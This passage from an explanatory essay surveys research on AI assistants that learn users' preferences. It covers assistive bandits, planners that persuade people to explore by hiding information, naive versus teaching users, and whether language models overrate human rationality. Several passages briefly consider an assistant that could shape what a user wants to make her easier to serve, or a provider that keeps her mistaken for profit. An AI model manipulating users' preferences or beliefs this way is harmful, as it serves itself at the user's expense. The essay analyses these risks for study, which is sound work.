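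She doesn't have to intend any of this. A greedy learner, by comparison, reveals a reward only when that reward changes her favourite. If she has enjoyed one drink 8 times out of 10 and another 1 time out of 2, she will ask for the first again whether or not she enjoys her next cup of it.

The report is perfect only if there are just two possible rewards. If she could enjoy a drink a little or a lot, her decision to stay or switch would show only whether it was good enough. A perfect report also requires her to keep making requests in the same way while the robot ignores many of them, and a real person might stop.

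Chan and colleagues also worked out how much her requests must convey. Suppose each of N arms is equally likely to be the best. If the robot is to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, her requests must give it at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With eight arms and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 1.7 bits. With two arms the formula gives a negative number and so rules nothing out.

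### Five simulated learners

The experiments used four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a separate neural network to assist each simulated learner, then tested every network with every learner. They also trained one to assist a person who knew the best arm but erred at random. The table shows how much assistance raised or lowered each learner's total reward.

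| Learner's strategy | Robot trained for that strategy | Robot trained for someone who knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with 10% random requests | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (asks for each arm as often as she thinks it is the best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms she is unsure about, with some noise) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
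| Gittins index (the ideal strategy for an endless bandit with discounted rewards) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The Gittins learner did best alone, with a regret of 3.2. Help reduced the win-stay learner's regret from about 7 to 3.5. According to the table, the assisted Gittins learner had a regret of about 3.9, so the win-stay learner did better than the Gittins learner when both had help, despite doing worse alone.

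Part of that result comes from imperfect training. An ideal robot would never do worse than a Gittins learner alone, because it could copy her requests, so in theory the two teams should perform about equally well. The more reliable finding is that a learner's success by herself is a poor predictor of how well she will do with help. A much better predictor was how much information her early requests gave about the best arm, which had a correlation of −0.82 with assisted regret across twelve strategies.

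In another version, the robot either pulled an arm itself or let her choose one, and could learn from her only when she chose. The trained robot first tried the arms at random so she could learn about them, then let her choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm she seemed to prefer. A robot trained for someone who already knew her tastes skipped the first stage.

No people took part in these experiments, and each robot had been trained on a known strategy with known odds. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to a human who dislikes risk, but lets the assistant observe the possible rewards directly. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) keeps the harder condition, in which the system sees only whether a user accepts each recommendation, while she privately learns how much she likes what she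 accepts. The system performs worse than it would if it could see her rewards. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) adds that a user's judgement of an item becomes more accurate only after she has tried similar ones. The system should therefore treat her early choices as less reliable than her later ones.

### Persuading short-sighted people to explore

Unlike the robot in the assistive bandit, a website that recommends restaurants cannot override people's choices, but it can control what they know when they choose. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, worked out how a planner should use that control to help people who choose one after another, once each. They mention the navigation app Waze, whose president admitted that the app sometimes sends drivers along a road because it lacks information about that road.

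In their example, the first and second options have fixed values that are the same for everyone. The first value is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 5, and the second anywhere between −5 and 5, so the averages are 2 and 0. Everybody knows these ranges, but nobody knows the actual values.

The first person takes the first option, and only she and the planner learn its value. If the planner published that value, the second option would usually go untried, as with the two restaurants. The second person would take the second option only if the first option was worth less than 0, which happens one time in six.

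Suppose the planner instead keeps the value secret and recommends the second option whenever the first is worth 1 or less. The second person knows this rule, and she reasons as follows:

- If the planner recommends the second option, the first must be worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. The second is also worth 0 on average, so she has nothing to gain by refusing.
- If the planner recommends the first option, it must be worth between 1 and 5, or 3 on average. She is glad to take it.

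A threshold slightly below 1 would give her a positive reason to follow the first kind of advice. Either way, the chance that she tries the second option rises from one in six to about one in three.

She expects 2 under this policy, the same as if she ignored the planner and took the first option. If the planner told her everything, she would expect about 2.08. She loses about 0.08 from the secrecy, while each person after her gains about 0.17 because the planner more often knows both values and can recommend the better option.

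The planner can persuade later people to take larger risks. When the third person hears "take the second option", the second person may already have tried it and found it better. That possibility makes the advice attractive enough that the planner can also use it to have the third person test the second option in some cases where the first was worth more than 1. Kremer and colleagues proved that the number of people who have to explore stays below a fixed limit, so the average loss per person shrinks towards zero as the line grows.

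*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extended the method to more than two options and to rewards that vary from person to person. The planner then needs many trials of each option, and it hides each trial among many rounds in which it recommends whatever looks best. A person who receives a recommendation can't tell whether it is a trial, but it is probably good advice. As the line of people grows, regret increases no faster than for the best methods that can simply give orders, apart from a fixed initial loss, which can be very large if people start with a low opinion of an option.

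For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins gives a simple rule for how many trials the planner can hide. Let G be the new option's expected advantage, given what the planner knows. People will follow the advice if the share of trials is below one third of the average of G, counting negative values as 0. The rule is safe but very cautious. For the two restaurants, it allows a trial one time in 60, while the true limit is one in three.

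All of these results assume that people trust the planner to follow its announced policy and that they reason correctly about probabilities. Slivkins points out that real people may dislike being chosen to explore, or may refuse advice that comes without evidence.

### Why the method does not carry over to one person

Unlike the people in the line, who are strangers choosing once each, one after another, the woman with the two drinks chooses repeatedly and remembers what she drank. She is uncertain about her own tastes, while they are uncertain about the quality of the options, which is the same for everyone. The planner knows more about past outcomes than any of them, but her assistant knows less than she does because only she can tell how much she enjoyed a drink.

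Withholding information can't make her try the new drink. Her familiar drink is certain to be worth 0.5 and the new one is worth 0.4 on average, so hiding information about the familiar drink couldn't make the new one look better. Kremer and colleagues state more generally that everybody will choose the familiar option, whatever the planner recommends, unless it might turn out to be worth less than the new one's average.

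The assistant also has less need for secrecy. A person in the line who explores does so for strangers, so explaining the benefits may not persuade her. The woman explores for her own later benefit, so an assistant could simply tell her that a trial is likely to be worthwhile. If she is too short-sighted to care, it could make the trial more attractive. Kremer and colleagues suggest that a planner with money to spend should use it to persuade the second person in line. A biscuit worth slightly more than 0.1 to the woman, served only with the new drink, would be enough to persuade her.

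In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) studied a consumer who learns her own fixed tastes from experience while a provider decides which goods she consumes together. She knows how much she enjoyed the whole bundle, but has to work out how much each part contributed. If something new is served with a biscuit, it should therefore be a biscuit she already knows.

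Suppose a person thinks coffee is worth 3 to her and cake 5, when coffee is actually worth 5 and cake 3. If the provider always serves them together, she expects 8 and gets 8 on average, so she has no reason to correct either mistake. If it served them separately, she would soon notice. A provider that profits from selling cake could therefore keep her in error indefinitely by always serving the two together. Della Lena and colleagues found that when the provider knows her mistakes, she learns most from being served single goods. Even a provider that doesn't know them can slow her learning by repeating popular combinations, or speed it up by breaking them apart. An assistant that shares her reward has a reason to break them apart, but a shop may not.

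### Preferences that form during a conversation

People who do not know what they like can't always answer questions about their preferences. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a beginner buying hiking boots. She can state her size and budget, but if she has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), she has no preference about it to report.

They divide a product's features into three types. A person can state her preferences about some features, such as price, when asked. She can form preferences about others only after seeing examples, and about the rest only after someone explains a technical point. Which type a feature belongs to depends on the person.

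In a study with 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants could state a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation. The study counted any stated preference as a success, so it doesn't show whether people would have been happy with the sweater.

Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users who started with few preferences. An assistant had five turns of conversation before it recommended five items, and it succeeded only if the user picked the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start, but it succeeded only 27.6 per cent of the time in conversation. No model exceeded 56 per cent with any type of product. The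 assistants often asked many questions that the users couldn't answer, and didn't teach them enough to recognise the right item.

These results weaken the case for simply asking. If the woman in the node game had never used a GPU, the assistant would have to explain the difference or let her try both before she could answer, so asking would take more effort.

Although Saracay and colleagues write of users "constructing" preferences, their simulated users each have a fixed target item from the start. The assistant can help them discover what they want but can't change it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that real preferences are less stable, and that AI systems help shape what people come to want. It proposes measuring and governing that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed.

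In assistance games, the assistant cannot influence what the human wants, even in the version by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues where her preferences change. If it could, it might raise her reward by teaching her to love whatever is easiest to provide, and that would count as help in the model.

It would be hard to tell from her behaviour whether this had happened. Della Lena and colleagues show that a person with fixed tastes can appear to change her mind, because her estimates of those tastes shift with the combinations she has experienced. If the woman asks for the new drink after a month of drinking it, she may have discovered that she always liked it, or she may have grown to like it because the assistant kept serving it.

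## Whether people choose naively, and what a wrong assumption costs

To learn from a woman's choices, an assistant has to assume something about why she makes them. If she chooses naively, picking dark roast coffee over light means she prefers dark roast. If she is trying to tell the assistant something, the same choice may mean that she wants something unrelated, such as fish for dinner. In experiments, most people pursue what they want when nobody is learning from them, but many of them, though not all, behave differently when somebody is.

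### People asked to teach

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues compared people doing a task with people also showing it to someone else. In their first experiment, 60 participants moved through a grid with three possible goals, knowing in each round which goal held the reward. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves but not being told where the reward was.

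Arriving at the goal was enough to show where the reward was, but the second group, who were showing the task, still tended to take routes that ruled out the other goals. For two of the goals, one route was more revealing than another, and the second group took it in an average of 1.82 rounds out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the first group. For the third goal, the researchers' model predicted no difference, but the second group swerved more often on the way there.

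The second experiment, also with 60 people, was about preferences rather than places. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. People earning points only for themselves took efficient routes to the goal. Others knew that a learner would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. This second group walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe colours. A standard learning algorithm, which assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task, learned more from these demonstrations than from the efficient ones.

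These people could teach by taking extra steps on safe tiles, which took time but lost no points, so they gave up much less than a woman who drinks the wrong coffee to send a message. They also had explicit instructions and a financial reason to help the learner, whom they believed to be another person.

Even under these conditions, some people did not teach. Milli and Dragan reanalysed the second experiment to check whether a naive or a pedagogic model better fitted each participant's moves. The naive model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of people playing only for themselves. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those who were supposed to be teaching, and the rest moved more like people playing for themselves.

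Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each step of a teacher's route is pedagogic with probability α and naive otherwise. The best single value of α for the whole group was 0.5, but estimates for individuals fell roughly into two clusters. People apparently differed in how often they chose pedagogically, so the group value describes few of them well.

### People who know a system is learning from them

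Nobody tells users of a music or video service to teach it, but they may know that it learns from what they do. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether this knowledge changes how users behave. A naive user, as in Emmons and colleagues' definition of acting naively, considers only her immediate benefit, while a strategic user also considers how her response will affect later recommendations.

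A naive user should make the same choices however she thinks the algorithm works, and whether or not she expects it to recommend anything to her later. The researchers therefore varied both beliefs. They built a music player and recruited 750 people, 657 of whom they included in the analysis. Some participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while others thought the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. After a warm-up session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about the weighting. The songs were random in every case, so only people's beliefs differed.

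Both beliefs affected how people behaved. People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked their listening time. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song.

The ratings are weak evidence against naive choice as Emmons and colleagues define it, because pressing a button doesn't make a song less enjoyable. A user who presses it to inform the algorithm is choosing between equally enjoyable options, which their definition allows. The shorter listening times are stronger evidence. Cen and colleagues suggest that people gave up some enjoyment to get through more songs and provide more feedback. But people who believed they were testing a system for discovering music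 might have skipped around more for its own sake.

If participants were acting strategically, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations from it, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it affected them more than the others. Some participants may have pressed "like" more often simply because the instructions mentioned it. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, since people told only about listening time gave fewer ratings than people told nothing about how the algorithm learned.

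In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described behaving strategically on their own accounts, 28 per cent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and its results varied widely. One participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. Another withheld the thumbs-up from songs they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. A third gave videos misleading likes and dislikes on YouTube to remain unpredictable. An assistant would misread this last person if it assumed they were either naive or trying to teach it.

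Stronger evidence that people will pay to teach a machine comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything, so refusing an unfair offer loses her money now but may teach a learner to make fairer ones. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their choices to teach an AI routines they wanted it to learn. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The same team had already reported, in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, that people were willing to lose money to do this. A naive human would not. However, these people were teaching an AI how to treat others, which may matter more to them than teaching it which coffee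 they like.

Teaching also requires some thought about how the learner will interpret a choice, and people don't usually take this kind of reasoning very far. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments with a game in which everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to a given fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If the others all realise this, the best choice is about 22, and further steps of this reasoning lead down to 0. In a classic experiment, nobody picked 0 and only 6 per cent picked a number below 10. With just two players, the lower number always wins, yet only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of people attending academic conferences on decision-making picked 0.

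A pedagogic human needs only one such step, from her choice to the assistant's response. How far ahead she reasons may depend on what she thinks of the assistant. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used the same number game to study how people play against language models. If people expect a model to be rational and cooperative, as the title says, they have more reason to send it a subtle signal.

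### Two ways to misread her

Since people differ, an assistant will sometimes mistake a teacher for a naive chooser, or assume that a naive chooser is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan proved that the person and the assistant get no more reward under the second mistake than under the first, and often get less.

Let Hₙ be a naive human and Rₙ the robot that responds best to her. Let Hₚ be a pedagogic human, who chooses with Rₙ in mind, and let Rₚ be the robot that responds best to Hₚ. If U is the expected reward of a pair, then

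U(Hₚ, Rₚ) ≥ U(Hₚ, Rₙ) ≥ U(Hₙ, Rₙ) ≥ U(Hₙ, Rₚ).

The proof has one line for each inequality:

- Rₚ is the best response to Hₚ, so Rₙ can do no better with her.
- Hₚ does at least as well with Rₙ as Hₙ does, because she has adapted her choices to that robot.
- Rₙ is the best response to Hₙ, so Rₚ can do no better with her.

The result holds for any game in which both players receive the same reward. It requires only that the pedagogic human do at least as well with Rₙ as a naive human would, so she doesn't have to be a perfect teacher, or even a rational one.

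The same paper's example of a path across the grass shows how the two mistakes differ. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that walking on the grass is allowed, and then sees the human stay on the pavement. If it assumes she is naive, it lowers that chance to one third, since she might have taken the pavement anyway. If it assumes she is teaching, it lowers the chance to zero, since a teacher would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a naive human therefore learns too little from her, though its belief still moves in the right direction, while the opposite mistake can make it certain of something false.

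The ranking does not tell a designer which robot to build when she isn't sure what kind of human it will meet. It compares what the pairs earn, while the designer needs to know how much each robot would lose by being wrong. In the block game, suppose the robot starts with a 20 per cent belief that the human wants the low shape, and nobody makes mistakes. The average scores are:

| Robot | Naive human | Pedagogic human |
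|---|---|---|
| Assumes she is naive | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Assumes she is teaching | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The first robot always builds the L, which is right in 80 per cent of games. The second builds whatever a teacher signals, but when a naive human wants an L, it misreads them half the time.

The ranking holds in this table, but each robot loses 0.4 if its assumption is wrong, so the designer should build the second robot if the human is more likely than not to be teaching. If the initial belief in the low shape is 30 per cent, the second robot is better when the chance that she is teaching exceeds one in seven. If that belief is 10 per cent, the chance must exceed seven in nine. Assuming that she is naive protects against the worst case, but it does not always give the best average result.

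### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. Three colours, each safe or dangerous, give eight possible sets of rewards. Each robot started with equal probabilities for all eight, updated those probabilities after observing a participant's route, and guessed the most probable set.

As the theory predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with people who were playing for themselves than the robot that assumed naivety did with teachers. But with teachers, the robot that assumed naivety also did at least as well as the robot that assumed teaching, whereas the theory predicts that it would do worse. Its lead was not statistically significant.

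The robot that assumed it was being taught had a good model of teachers by the usual standards. Earlier work had fitted its settings to human demonstrations, and it did better than the other robot when simulated teachers followed the model exactly. Real teachers must have departed from the model in ways that misled the robot.

One explanation is that some of the teachers didn't follow the pedagogic model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70 per cent did, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 per cent, but this was still higher than the other robot's accuracy, which hardly changed. This therefore explains only part of the result, and Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unidentified departures from the model.

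They also tried giving the robot a more realistic model of the teachers, in which each step was either naive or pedagogic. This model predicted the teachers' moves much better than a purely naive or purely pedagogic one, but the robot's guesses about rewards did not improve.

### Why better predictions can mean worse inferences

A model of human behaviour can be good at predicting what people do and bad at working out what they want. Suppose people who prefer coffee ask for it 80 per cent of the time, people who prefer tea ask for coffee 20 per cent of the time, and both groups are equally large. Nearly everyone picks up the cup with their right hand. One model is correct about which hand people use but assumes that everyone asks for each drink half the time. The other is correct about how often each group asks for each drink but assumes that people use either hand equally often.

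The first model gives a probability of about 0.5 to a right-handed request for the favourite drink and about the same to one for the other drink. The second model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The first model is therefore the better predictor overall, because it better predicts which hand people use. But hand use reveals nothing about preferences, and an assistant that uses the first model learns nothing about anyone's taste. With the second model, it can guess each person's favourite with 80 per cent accuracy.

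Milli and Dragan prove the same point with an invented set of nine observations. Three come from people with one preference and six from people with another, but the robot assumes that the two preferences are equally common. A third of each group takes the same ambiguous action. If the robot's model has these frequencies exactly right, the robot is undecided whenever it sees that action. If the model wrongly puts the larger group's frequency at two-thirds, the robot favours that group by two to one. These are the correct odds, because two people in the larger group and one in the smaller group took the action.

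The inaccurate model gives better inferences here only because its error cancels another one, the robot's belief that the groups are equally large. If the robot knew their true sizes, the accurate model would do better. The example with the cups doesn't depend on a mistake like this, since both models there are wrong about something but only one is wrong about what matters.

A developer could avoid the problem by choosing the model that best recovers people's preferences, instead of the one that best predicts their actions. Milli and Dragan mention this option but point out that the optimisation is much harder. It also requires examples of people whose preferences the developer already knows.

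### Whether a pragmatic assistant is easier to steer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the human's control over the outcome matters as well as accuracy. In their view, an assistant that reads her choices pragmatically gives her more control, because it responds more strongly to what she does, whether or not its model of her is correct.

The block game supports them. With the same 20 per cent initial belief, the robot that assumes naivety averages a respectable 1.6 only because most people want an L. Anyone who wants the low shape gets 0 and can do nothing about it. With the pragmatic robot, a naive human who wants an L may get the wrong shape at first, but if she notices that a block on top always produces an L, she can get an L from then on.

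This advantage of pragmatic reading depends on her learning how the robot responds. If she keeps placing her block at random, the pair still averages 1.2. The advantage also matters less if she wants the same shape every time and the robot remembers earlier games, because the robot that assumes she chooses naively would then learn her goal after a few rounds.

Milli and Dragan also want robots that people can teach, but suspect that simpler ones may be easier to teach. The existing evidence can't settle this. The people in the tile experiment never saw how either robot interpreted their routes, so they had no chance to adapt to it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated how idealised players would behave and did not test their robot with people.

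### The two mistakes in the node example

The difference between the two mistakes can be large in the node example, where both nodes are CPU nodes. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the woman is a GPU user and knows nothing about which brands she prefers. If it ignores her choice, it will later pick a GPU node and be right nine times in ten.

Suppose the assistant instead expects a code in which Intel means "GPU user" and AMD means "CPU user". If she is naive, she takes the brand she likes, which is worth 1. The assistant then discards what it already knew and infers her type from a choice unrelated to it, so it picks the right type only half the time and earns 5. The total is 6, compared with 10 if it had ignored her choice.

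| Assistant | Naive human | Human who signals her type |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the code | 6 | 10.5 |
| Ignores her choice | 10 | 9.5 |
| Disguises one node as a GPU node | 10.5 | 10.5 |

As Milli and Dragan's ranking predicts, the pair does better when the assistant mistakes a signaller for a naive human (9.5 points) than when it mistakes a naive human for a signaller (6 points). But the middle step of their proof fails here. When the assistant ignores her choice, a woman who follows the code gives up half a point on average and gains nothing, so she does worse than a naive human. The theorem covers teachers who have adapted to an assistant that assumes they are naive, but this code is meant for an assistant that does not assume that.

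An assistant that expects the code gains 1 if she follows it and loses 4 if she doesn't, so expecting it is worthwhile only if the chance that she follows it exceeds 80 per cent. In the tile experiment, 70 per cent of teachers fitted the pedagogic model. Even if the same share of people followed the code, the assistant would do better to ignore her choice. The true share would probably be much lower, because walking over safe tiles is a more obvious way to teach than an arbitrary code about processors.

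An assistant that is unsure about her can weigh both assumptions using Bayes' rule, and will then act on the apparent signal only above the same 80 per cent threshold. This works if it has good estimates of how many people use the code and of what people do when they don't use it. The disappointing result with the more realistic model of teachers suggests that such estimates can be hard to use well.

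The disguise avoids the problem because a naive GPU user and one who wants to signal her type both take the apparent GPU node. The result is 10.5 either way, provided the naive user believes the label enough to act on it. A user who wants to signal her type might follow the labels even if she knew one was false, because they give her choice an obvious meaning.

A direct question is as robust as the disguise, since both kinds of human can answer it. Uncertainty about how the human chooses is therefore a good reason not to rely on a code, but it isn't a reason to prefer the disguise to a question.

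### What language models assume about people

An assistant built on a language model may have no explicit formula for how people choose, but its predictions and inferences still reflect assumptions about this. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked several models to predict what people would choose in 9,831 problems involving gambles. For example, a person might choose between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. They compared the models' predictions with people's choices and with a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value.

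People's choices correlated with the rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 but with people's actual choices at only 0.61. When it was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the human participants chose.

The second part of the study tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. Participants in an earlier experiment had ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Choosing one sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. When the options were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

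People interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are, and language models do much the same. Even a model's wrong inferences therefore seem natural to its users. If a woman mistakenly takes the worse of two options, the model may infer that she prefers it, as a human observer might.

In the study with sweets, the rational model describes a person who chooses for herself with some random error and has nobody to teach. A language model that interprets choices this way is closer to a robot that assumes people choose naively, which Milli and Dragan rank as the safer assumption. But none of the choosers knew that an assistant was learning from them, so the study doesn't show how a model would interpret a user who knew.

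Models may overestimate people's foresight in games with other players. Alekseenko and colleagues had five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play the number game against opponents described as the groups from earlier experiments. The models tended to treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, they often played "too smart" and lost. For example, if the average is 30 and the target is two-thirds of it, the winning number is 20, so a player who chose 0 because she expected everyone else to do the same misses by 20.

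An assistant with this tendency would be prone to the worse of the two mistakes, looking for a lesson in a naive choice. But the tendency isn't universal. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a different game, about requesting sums of money, in which language models reasoned less deeply than people.

Some of the difference between models and people seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a model trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. The researchers measured how well each model's probabilities for the possible decisions matched 10,050 real decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

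The base model predicted people better than the model with further training in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It kept its advantage when the instructions explicitly asked what a human would do, and the gap grew with model size. But in single-round games, the models with further training were the better predictors about four times as often as the base models. They were also the better predictors about twice as often for choices between lotteries, and they did better in the first round of the longer games.

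Shapira and colleagues conclude that the further training pushes a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. This works well for simple choices, where people often behave that way, but less well once they start to reward and punish each other and adapt to each other's behaviour. An assistant that serves the same person for months is in this kind of repeated relationship, although its user has less reason to bluff or retaliate than a player in a bargaining game.

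The result concerns only predictions. A developer using a base model might therefore predict a user's next choice more accurately but learn less about what the user wants, if the base model is better mainly at predicting details unrelated to the user's preferences.
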